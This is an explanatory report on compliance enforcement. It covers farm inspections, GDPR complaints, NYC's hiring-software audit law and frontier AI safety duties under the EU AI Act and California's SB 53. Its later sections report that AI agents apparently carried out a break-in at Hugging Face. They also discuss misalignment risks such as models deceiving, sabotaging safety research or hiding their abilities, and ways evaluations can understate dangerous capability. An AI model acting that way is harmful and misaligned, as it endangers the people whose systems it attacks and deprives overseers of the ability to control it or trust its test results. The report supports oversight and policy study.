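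Inspectors found violations in about 22% of their farm inspections in 2022 and 2023. Regulators are supposed to concentrate on riskier farms, so the rate across all farms may be lower. The figures also somewhat undercount inspections, because some councils did not reply and one national agency supplied figures only for England. These gaps would have to be enormous to change the overall conclusion.

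The number of inspectors a regulator reports can greatly overstate how much inspecting it does. Northern Ireland reported 391 staff who take part in inspections, or one for every 62 farms, compared with about one for every 874 in the rest of the country. Yet it inspected only about 3% of its farms in 2023, fewer than two farms per staff member. Presumably, most of these staff spend most of their time on other duties.

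Other people complain about the treatment of farm animals. Councils in England, Scotland and Wales received 4,778 complaints in 2023, and about 40% concerned transport. Farm animals spend very little of their lives in lorries, but people can see them there, whereas few outsiders see inside a shed. The complaints therefore probably reflect what the public can observe as well as where animals suffer. Campaigners also send undercover investigators onto farms, which is one of the few ways to learn about conditions there without an inspector.

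Webb reports that in 2024 only 54% of complaints to councils led to an inspection. Prosecutions are rarer, and in 2022 and 2023 they amounted to 0.55% of the number of complaints. That percentage is a poor measure of enforcement because some complaints are bound to be mistaken. Bowles, the foundation's director, gives a more useful figure for 2024, when 2.2% of confirmed violations on farms led to a prosecution.

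A low prosecution rate does not always mean that enforcement has failed. A letter from the council may persuade a farmer to repair a water trough, and the foundation's figures leave out such informal measures. But Bowles reports that more than half of local authorities took no formal enforcement action, even when they had identified clear breaches. Formal action includes notices that order a farmer to improve conditions, so these authorities were not simply issuing notices instead of prosecuting.

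### Data protection and the limits of complaints

European data protection law makes it much easier for affected people to complain. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone whose personal data a company handles can complain to a national authority for free. Campaign groups can also complain on people's behalf. One of them, noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, specialises in these cases. It can supply the legal knowledge that ordinary website users lack, and it spares them the work of pursuing a claim over a small loss.

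The authority still needs staff to investigate complaints. A person can fill in a complaint form in an hour, but officials may need months to work out what a large company does with its data. If an authority can complete 1,000 investigations a year and receives 5,000 complaints, it must turn most of them away, examine them superficially or let the queue grow by 4,000 a year. The GDPR allows for this by requiring authorities to investigate complaints only "to the extent appropriate".

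Cross-border cases take more work because one country's authority usually leads the investigation and authorities in other countries can object to its draft decision. In 2025, the EU adopted a further regulation that sets deadlines for these cases. Deadlines can stop an authority from neglecting a case, but they do not give it more investigators, so an understaffed authority may meet them by examining each case less carefully.

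### Complaints about frontier developers

Fear and expense can keep people from reporting a skipped safety test, but a more basic reason is that skipping it injures nobody at first. Suppose that skipping a test raises the chance of a serious accident from 1% to 2%. In 98 cases out of 100 there will be no accident, so nobody will have an injury to report. In the other two there will be an accident, but one of these would have happened anyway. Even a victim who learned about the skipped test could not be sure that it caused the accident.

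Before an accident, its future victims do not know who they are, and each faces only a tiny risk. If the accident in this example would kill one million people out of eight billion, the skipped test adds about one in 800,000 to the average person's risk of death. Few people would spend an afternoon on a complaint about that, even though the expected number of additional deaths is 10,000. This is Olson's problem on a very large scale, and the public also does not know about the test.

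People who suffer a smaller incident may notice the harm but not know whom to blame. A hospital that finds an intruder in its computer network may be able to see which files the intruder copied, but not whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own), let alone which company's model was involved. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed a break-in in July 2026, OpenAI had not yet found that its agents had probably carried it out. Even a victim who identifies the model would not know whether its developer had broken a safety duty.

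Anyone who gets past these obstacles still needs somewhere to complain. Under Article 89 of the EU AI Act, downstream providers, the companies that build products on a developer's model, have a formal right to complain to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They must describe the facts, identify the provisions concerned and explain why they think the developer broke them. A downstream provider would notice if the developer failed to supply the technical documentation that the Act requires it to share, but would be much less likely to notice a missing test for biological weapons. It may also hesitate to accuse a supplier its product depends on, much as a worker hesitates to accuse her employer.

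Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. These experts have technical knowledge that most outsiders lack, and no supplier can punish them for speaking up. But they do not work inside the developers, so they must first learn about the danger some other way. The Commission can demand information from a developer at the panel's request, but the panel has to justify the request, which is difficult if it does not yet suspect anything.

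Other people can use Article 85, which lets anyone complain to a national market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act. But that authority cannot enforce the duties on general-purpose models, because the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to do so. The authority could at most ask the Commission to act.

Under SB 53, a member of the public who reports an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services must explain why it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and an outsider will often lack the information to do so. The law does not give the public a right to sue a developer for breaking its safety duties. It creates private claims only for employees whom a developer punishes for reporting problems.

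Outsiders can check compliance with some duties without special access. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce the risk of catastrophe, and anyone can see whether a company has done so. Researchers, journalists and campaigners read these documents closely and can compare what a company promised with what it later published about a particular model. Because they don't work for the company, they can complain without risking their jobs. AI developers therefore have better-informed critics than most livestock farms do. But critics who rely on published documents will mainly find omissions and contradictions. They are unlikely to notice that a test was run badly if the developer's report on it is complete and consistent.

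## How companies come to comply on paper

A company can have complete and consistent documents without changing its conduct or planning to deceive anyone. Sociologists who study organisations describe a process that starts when a legislature imposes a duty without saying exactly what counts as compliance. Companies have to decide this themselves, and they create policies, offices and training to match. Regulators and courts also need a way to tell who has complied, and over time they come to accept the policies and offices as proof.

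### From a vague duty to a visible structure

Organisations often have reasons to adopt a structure whether or not it works. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many formal structures, such as departments and written procedures, reflect what society expects a proper organisation to have. An organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy and resources and is more likely to survive. But these structures may not suit its daily work, so it keeps the two separate, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. For example, a factory might have a safety committee that meets every month and keeps careful minutes while supervisors run the machines as they did before.

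Meyer and Rowan also argued that such organisations reduce their internal coordination and control to stay legitimate. Even in a place full of procedures, looking closely is risky for the people in charge. If the factory's managers compared the committee's minutes with what happens on the floor, they would find a gap and have to either close it or knowingly leave it open.

The US Civil Rights Act banned employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin but did not clearly define discrimination. In her 1992 article *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, the sociologist of law Lauren Edelman argued that employers therefore had to work out what the term meant and measure their own compliance, according to *Organizations and Law*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode about her work.

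Suppose an employer with 5,000 staff responds to an anti-discrimination law by appointing an equal opportunity officer, writing a policy and setting up a complaints procedure. A visitor could confirm in an hour that these exist. To find out whether managers promote women as readily as equally good men, the visitor would need years of personnel records and a statistician, and the company could still dispute the result. Because the officer and the policy are easier to see, people start to judge the company by them, and its rivals copy them. After some years, a company without an equal opportunity officer appears to be breaking the law, even though the law does not require one.

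In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) argued that judges had come to defer to symbolic compliance. Suppose a woman sues the hypothetical employer for passing her over for promotion. Its lawyers produce the policy and the complaints procedure, and the judge treats them as evidence that the company treats women fairly. The judge may ask why she never used the procedure, but not whether it has ever helped anyone. Edelman calls this process the endogeneity of law, meaning that the organisations a law regulates help determine what it requires.

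Some new AI laws could also allow companies to comply only on paper. Under Connecticut's SB5, using automated hiring software is no defence to a discrimination claim, but evidence of anti-bias testing can count, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). If courts accept a test report without examining how the employer tested its software and what it did about the results, employers will have a reason to buy the cheapest report rather than test well.

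More precise drafting prevents compliance on paper only if the law specifies what companies must do. A law can specify every heading in a required document and still leave the company free to ignore what it wrote. The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires have some of this weakness, since each large frontier developer writes its own.

### Why officials accept documents

Officials often know that a policy proves little, but they may not have time to look for better evidence. Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* describes front-line public service staff, such as teachers, police officers and social workers, who have wide discretion but huge caseloads, ambiguous goals and inadequate resources. They are supposed to decide each case on its merits, but their jobs make this impossible. They cope by rationing their effort, favouring applicants with the qualities their organisation likes, rubber-stamping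 applications and turning individual decisions into routines.

Lipsky wrote about officials who deal directly with the public, but an official who oversees companies can face the same pressures. Suppose she is responsible for 200 companies and has 1,600 working hours a year. Reading a company's policy takes two hours. Checking whether the company follows it, using interviews and internal records, takes 80. She could read all 200 policies in 400 hours, or spend the whole year fully investigating 20 companies. A sensible plan might be to read every policy and spend the remaining 1,200 hours investigating the 15 companies that worried her most.

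Suppose an inspector oversees 200 companies. She could spend three months reading all their safety policies and the other nine on 15 investigations of whether companies follow them. Her agency may not reward that plan. If her manager counts completed reviews, the investigations will add little to her total. By reading policies all year, she could review each company's policy four times, for a total of 800 reviews. The agency's annual report would look impressive, but nobody at the agency would know whether any company did what its policy said.

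Officials have a similar reason to prefer easy cases. They can easily prove that a company has no written policy, but if it has one, its lawyers can argue for months over whether it was followed. Officials may therefore penalise a small, well-run company that never wrote anything down and leave alone a badly run one with excellent paperwork. The Norwegian environmental inspectors who seemed to emphasise institutional requirements over emission caps may have faced a choice like this, although they may also have believed that good procedures lead to lower emissions.

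### Whether paper compliance can change conduct

The Norwegian inspectors could reasonably have believed this. A company may hire a compliance officer for show, but the officer may take the job seriously, make friends among the managers and talk them out of a bad decision. If the company later has an accident, investigators can learn from the officer's records who knew about the danger and when. Employees can use a written policy too, because it is easier to tell a manager that he is breaking the company's own rule than that he is being unfair.

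An officer whom a company hires for show may have no authority and may leave when she realises this. An internal complaints procedure can keep disputes away from regulators and courts, which benefits the company whether or not it helps the person who complained.

In the summary of a research grant she held in the 1990s, Edelman noted that earlier studies had shown that employers created structures to symbolize attention to the law. Those studies gave few clues about whether the structures led employees to assert their rights when they thought an employer had violated them.

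A researcher or regulator has to look beyond a structure to tell whether it has changed anything. The table lists some evidence that could help.

| Evidence | If the structure is only symbolic | If it has changed conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Compliance staff approve every plan | Managers sometimes delay or drop a plan because compliance staff object |
| Test results | A bad result goes into a file | The company changes the product and tests it again |
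| Internal complaints | People who complain gain nothing or lose their jobs | Some complaints succeed, and the people who made them stay |
| Outcomes that an outsider measures | They stay the same after the structure appears | They improve more than at similar companies without it |

The number of internal complaints does not belong in the table because it is ambiguous. A company may have few complaints because it treats its staff well or because it frightens them. A rise may mean that conditions have worsened or that people have begun to trust the procedure.

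Outcomes are the best evidence, but they need a fair comparison, because companies that appoint a compliance officer voluntarily may have been improving anyway. If a law requires an officer only above a certain size, such as 100 employees, researchers can compare outcomes more fairly by looking at companies with 100 to 110 employees and those with 90 to 99. The two groups should otherwise be much alike, unless some companies stay small to avoid the law.

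### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to check their hiring software for bias, and its enforcement illustrates most of the process by which companies come to comply on paper. The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use certain software to screen applicants for jobs or employees for promotion. Enforcement began in July 2023, according to Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring*.

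DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes three duties. An employer must have an independent auditor examine its hiring software for bias every year, post a summary of the latest audit on its website, and notify candidates that it will use the software to evaluate them.

The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races, including combinations such as Black women. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the group selected most often. If the software selects 60% of men and 45% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.75. None of the three duties requires the employer to fix or stop using software with a low ratio. An employer can therefore comply with Local Law 144 while publishing results that show its software selects men more often, although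 it may then face trouble under other anti-discrimination laws.

Illinois has instead made it a civil rights violation, since January 2026, for employers to use AI in employment decisions if its use has a discriminatory effect, according to the National Law Review article. Employers cannot satisfy that duty by producing a document, but someone still has to discover the discriminatory effect.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* sets a penalty of $500 to $1,500 for each violation after the first, and each day of using the software unlawfully is a separate violation. An employer that used unaudited software every day for a year could owe between $182,000 and $546,000 for the violations after the first. If an audit cost $40,000, skipping it would cost more on average once the chance of detection exceeded 22% at the lower figure or about 7% at the higher one. Whether the law deters employers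 therefore depends mostly on the city's ability to detect violations.

### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law covers only software that "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, as DLA Piper summarises them, software meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions that people reached by other means.

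An employer that gives equal weight to a software score, a CV and an interview can conclude that the law does not apply, because no criterion counts for more than the others. Outsiders cannot see the weights. They also cannot tell whether a recruiter with 2,000 applications reads them all or only the 100 with the highest scores. If the recruiter reads only those 100, the software has in effect rejected the other 1,900.

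Few employers have published audits. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that by September 2024 a crowd-sourced tracker listed 25 companies that had posted one, two of which later took theirs down. Cybersecurity Law Report's *NYC AI Audit Law* describes an informal search of the city's 20 largest employers that also found surprisingly few audits.

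Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who writes about hiring software, told Columbia News Service that the tracker's figure probably indicated low compliance. She said many employers used a loophole that excused them if they could claim some human involvement in hiring. But the rules still cover an employer that gives the software's score the most weight, even if a person makes the final decision. An employer that wrongly exempts itself this way is unlikely to be corrected unless the city asks how it hires.

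An employer that publishes no audit may be breaking the law, or the law may not apply to it. It may use no such software, or use it too lightly to be covered. It may also have misread the law or decided to ignore it. The city cannot tell these cases apart by checking employers' websites. *Null Compliance*, the title of Wright and colleagues' 2024 study of the law, describes this problem well. To interpret the low number of published audits, the city would need to know how many employers use software that the law covers, and employers do not have to report this.

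Even a published audit may reveal little. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, notes that the city's rules let auditors decide how to gain access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can also leave out some historical data, such as data from particular periods, if it discloses this. The city does not approve auditors. The law bars anyone with a financial interest in the employer or the software vendor from doing the audit, but auditors still have to find clients.

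### A regulator without expertise or complaints

The city assigned enforcement of Local Law 144 to its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Mayuga (2025), then head of the department, told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this. It had consulted the city's technology office on its rules and met with businesses, auditors and civil rights groups. She described its approach as "education-first" and said it had not received a significant number of complaints.

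Job applicants have little chance to complain. An applicant who hears nothing back does not know whether a person or a program rejected her, or how other applicants were treated. The notice that employers must give is supposed to help. But an employer that has decided the law does not cover it will not send one, so the applicants with the strongest grounds for complaint are the least likely to know they have any.

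### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, reported that the department's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 had been ineffective. Timko and Schmidt give the fullest summary of the audit in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for a consultancy that advises employers on bias audits, so they may gain from employers' worries about enforcement, but DLA Piper's account agrees with theirs on the main findings.

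The department received very few complaints about hiring software in the two years, according to the National Law Review article. The auditors tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's telephone line for information and complaints. Three-quarters of their calls never reached the department. Operators often sent callers to other agencies, and told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. The city's system did not record most of the calls as complaints about hiring software, and the department's website did not explain how to make such a complaint.

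Lost calls cannot explain much of the lack of complaints, though. If callers with real complaints fared as badly as the auditors, the department would have heard from a quarter of them, so the full number would be four times what it received. That would probably still be few for a city of more than eight million people. Most of the applicants the law protects probably never called.

The auditors also checked the department's review of 32 companies. The department had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who carried them out, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. If all 17 were real, the department had detected at most about 6% of the violations in the documents it examined.

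Lack of time or expertise may explain part of this, but the department also did not use the help available to it. It conducted the review without using the formal enforcement workbook it had written or asking the city's technology office for advice on potential violations.

The count of 17 potential violations does not measure how many New York employers break the law. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already posted audits, published by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. These employers had acknowledged that the law applied to them. Employers that wrongly treated themselves as exempt were not on the lists, so the department's review could not have caught them. A potential violation may also turn out to be lawful, and one company may account for several.

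The review supports the argument that paper compliance can be useful, since the auditors could find faults in these bias audits only because employers had published them. But the review also gives employers a reason not to publish, because posting a flawed audit gives the city evidence against them, while the city has no reason to look at an employer that posts nothing and says nothing. To remove the advantage of staying silent, the city would have to question some employers that have posted nothing.

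The auditors suggested that the department follow up job discrimination cases at the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and consumer protection complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, since either might name an employer or a vendor whose software the law covers. Local Law 144 allows the department to start such inquiries itself, but the department had rarely done so.

### The city's reply and the changes in 2026

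The department told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised changes including clearer complaint instructions, better tracking, more use of the technology office, and interviews and software demonstrations where they would help.

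The regulator declined to study why it received so few complaints, to create a process for finding unreported violations, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the auditors had found, although it said it might look at some of them. These refusals weaken its claim about non-compliance, because the measures it declined were the ones most likely to show whether employers were complying. A regulator that receives very few complaints and misses most of the problems in its own review will see little evidence of non-compliance whether or not employers obey the law.

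In 2026, a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, appointed Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run the department. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450. In September, Levine announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. That autumn, the department issued a policy statement warning companies against using algorithms in ways that might harm consumers or workers.

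These changes address Mayuga's complaint about expertise better than the promises in the department's reply. Whether job applicants will benefit depends on how the department uses its new staff, who also have to cover many other laws. Early in 2026, the city ordered it to prioritize action against deceptive subscriptions and set up a task force on hidden fees, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). Lawmakers are still gathering information about hiring software, and the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how algorithmic tools, including those that employers use in employment decisions, affect employees.

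In the department's largest settlement for workers so far, DoorDash agreed in September 2026 to pay $131.5 million over claims that it had underpaid delivery workers, paid them late or not paid them at all. The company must also set up a system for workers to send details of their trips directly to the new research division. Job applicants have no such details to send, so the division would have to get its evidence about hiring software from employers.

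## Mandatory safety evaluations for frontier AI developers

New York City's hiring law at least specified which ratio auditors had to calculate. Lawmakers cannot yet be that specific about frontier AI, because researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon or could escape its developer's control. A law can instead require developers to test their models properly and leave the details to experts, or it can require them to describe whatever testing they do. A company that tests badly violates the first kind of law but can comply with the second by describing its bad tests accurately. EU law requires proper testing, while California's SB 53 mostly requires developers to describe their testing, although it also requires them to keep the promises they publish.

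### The EU's duty to test

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The developer must evaluate such a model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. The developer must also document these tests and reduce the risks it finds.

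Article 55 does not name any tests, but the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives more detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, and developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. They agree to examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They also send the AI Office a report on each model.

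Signatories must also have independent external evaluators test the model. A developer may skip this if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment, or if it searches early for qualified evaluators and cannot find any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The developer initially judges whether either exception applies. An official could check the search from emails and advertisements, but would need to know a lot about both models to check a claim that the new one is at least as safe as the earlier one.

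In November 2026, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and how much computing power developers used.

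The computing figure helps determine whether Article 55 applies. A developer that used 1.1 × 10^25 operations could escape the presumption by reporting 0.9 × 10^25, much as a New York employer can decide that its hiring software falls outside the city's law. This is a minor problem with the largest developers, because their best models are well above the threshold. Their evaluation results are harder to trust than their computing figures.

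### California's duty to describe

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to follow the safety framework it publishes. The framework must address ten topics, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, and how it uses third parties to check both. The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

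Nothing on the list requires a particular test. Suppose Developer A promises to give every model 200 hacking challenges and to delay the release of any model that solves half of them. Developer B promises to "consider appropriate evaluations". If each runs only 50 challenges, A has broken the law but B probably has not. The duty to test under SB 53 is therefore only as strong as the developer's own promise. Tyler Johnston, founder of a watchdog group called the Midas Project, said in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) that it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". Developer A can also lower its promise to 50 challenges, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

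A company with demanding voluntary rules has a reason to keep them out of its legal framework. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an account of the Midas Project's findings, Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The compliance framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Keeping the two documents separate may not fully protect Anthropic, because SB 53 defines a framework broadly enough that the Attorney General could argue the voluntary policy counts too.

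When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk under its framework, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that. Developers may include all this in a system card, a document that many already publish with a new model. They may black out trade secrets and security details, but must explain why and keep the full text for five years.

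The public learns much less about models that a company uses only internally. The developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. A company that does little assessment therefore has little to report. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so watchdog groups cannot compare them with other information.

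This gap matters because models can do damage before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on experimental versions of OpenAI's models, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. A report due at release would have come too late to warn anyone about them. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

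### One evaluation from start to finish

Brundage and colleagues (2026) write in a paper on auditing frontier AI that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. OpenAI's tests of the hacking ability of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026, illustrate the difficulties. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes these tests in some detail.

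OpenAI first chose what to measure under its voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, which rates how dangerous a model's capabilities are in several areas. A model counts as "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI studied past incidents, concluded that severe attacks needed three skills, and picked one test for each. The skills were finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. OpenAI disclosed the main weaknesses of these tests, which gives readers a basis for criticising its choices. One test covers only web applications, and another uses a simulated network without defences that could disrupt an intruder. Readers still can't see which other tests the company considered and rejected.

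The company also has to test the version it releases. A model can change between evaluation and release, and outsiders generally have to take the developer's word that the changes were small. Gallagher describes a February 2026 update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Google's Gemini 3 model, that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had run further safety evaluations. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, which outsiders cannot check without Google's records.

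Next, the testers have to get the model to perform as well as it can, which researchers call elicitation. The number of attempts alone can change a result substantially. A model with a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts (1 − 0.9^12). In one of its tests, OpenAI made 16 attempts at each challenge and reported a score based on 12, so readers know roughly how persistent it was. They know less about how skilfully its engineers wrote the model's instructions and built its tools. Two engineers working for a week may get a much lower score from the same model than ten engineers working for two months.

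A developer can also omit results. CVE-Bench, the test OpenAI used for consistency, has 40 challenges, but the company ran only 34 because of technical problems. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on those. Its score on all 40 would have been between 76.5%, if it had failed the other six, and 91.5%, if it had solved them. Readers can calculate this range only because OpenAI disclosed the missing challenges. The omission did not affect the model's rating, since OpenAI treated it as High anyway. But a company whose model was close to a threshold could drop the challenges it expected the model to solve and report a reassuringly low score.

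Finally, someone has to decide what the scores mean. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex too inconsistent to count as High. That model scored 87% on CVE-Bench, and its successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 90%. With three attempts at each of 34 challenges, the difference is about three attempts out of 102. OpenAI's leaders and its internal Safety Advisory Group also considered other evidence, and they rated GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it deserved the rating.

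Companies have strong reasons to be less cautious. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, wrote that the policy's old version created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's systems lacked dangerous capabilities, because finding them could have forced a ruinous slowdown. According to Gallagher, Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. Outsiders would struggle to tell if it had, because they don't see a company's discussions of how to interpret ambiguous results.

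### What an official could check

An official with no access to a developer could still check whether it had met some of its duties. The table shows what the official could establish from published documents and what further evidence they would need.

| Question | Published documents | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer publish its framework and its report on time? | Enough on their own | None |
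| Does the report cover every risk in the framework? | Usually enough if both are specific | The full text of any passages the developer blacked out |
| Did it test the version it released? | Only the developer's word | Records identifying the model files it tested and released |
| Did it try hard to draw out dangerous capabilities? | Partial evidence, such as the number of attempts | Test logs, interviews with staff, or the model itself |
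| Did it leave out results? | Only the omissions it admits | A complete log of test runs |
| Did it interpret the threshold fairly? | Enough only if it published a precise threshold before testing | Records of the decision and the people who made it |

Mondaq cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed the states' computing threshold by 2027, few enough for one or two officials to read every public report. Checking the rows that need further evidence requires more people and different skills. An evaluator with access to a model can repeat a test and see whether it gets the same score. But if the developer had run the test five times and published the lowest score, the evaluator could learn this only from the logs or a member of staff.

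Some problems are visible only to people who know how the company normally works. ARI, a US advocacy group that wants government examiners to work inside developers, gives the hypothetical example of an examiner who learns that an evaluation now takes two weeks instead of six. The shorter evaluation might be just as good, perhaps because the company has automated it. The published report might look the same even if the evaluation had become worse, but the examiner would know to ask about the change.

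Even a formal demand for records may not produce them quickly. California's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas about the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. But OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

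### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The clearest public dispute about compliance with SB 53 concerns which safeguards OpenAI had to adopt after the GPT-5.3-Codex tests. Fortune (2026) reported when the model came out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bars the company from releasing a model rated High until safeguards are in place. OpenAI introduced several safeguards against misuse by hackers. The Midas Project claimed that the framework also required safeguards against misalignment, in case the model itself acted deceptively, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. It said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them and had therefore broken California law.

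OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. It said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and had relied on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

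If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI released a High model without the misalignment safeguards its framework requires, and anyone can find the breach by comparing two documents. If OpenAI's reading is right, whether there was a breach depends on how autonomous the model was, and the best evidence for that is inside the company. An ambiguous sentence in a framework can therefore make it hard for anyone outside the developer to check compliance.

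Critics disputed both parts of OpenAI's defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. This argument seems the strongest, because it holds even if OpenAI sincerely believed its interpretation. A company that clarifies a rule in the document announcing a release can choose the meaning that permits it.

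SB 53 excuses a misleading statement about compliance if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The exception does not mention the developer's separate duty to comply with its framework. So OpenAI's interpretation might protect it from a charge of misleading the public, but whether it broke its own rule would remain open.

Only the Attorney General could ask a court to decide. His office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing state laws, including those on AI, but could not confirm or deny any investigation. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning OpenAI's misalignment safeguards, this time for models it was using internally on a large scale. The Attorney General sued OpenAI that November over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The complaint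 alleges that the company failed to follow its internal policies.

By then, the Midas Project had made another accusation that required even less inside knowledge. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. The framework commits OpenAI to assessing each new model for the same four risks as the EU Code and assigning it a tier from one to three for each risk. According to Forlini, the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no such tiers. OpenAI assessed these models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. The Midas Project replied that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

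OpenAI's public reports do not include the tier assessments, and the reason is unclear. OpenAI may have skipped them, which would violate its framework. It may have done them but not reported them, which would probably violate SB 53's duty to summarise them. Or it may consider its other tests equivalent and argue that it has complied. The Attorney General could narrow down the explanation with one request for the assessments and the dates staff completed them.

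### How specific should the duties be?

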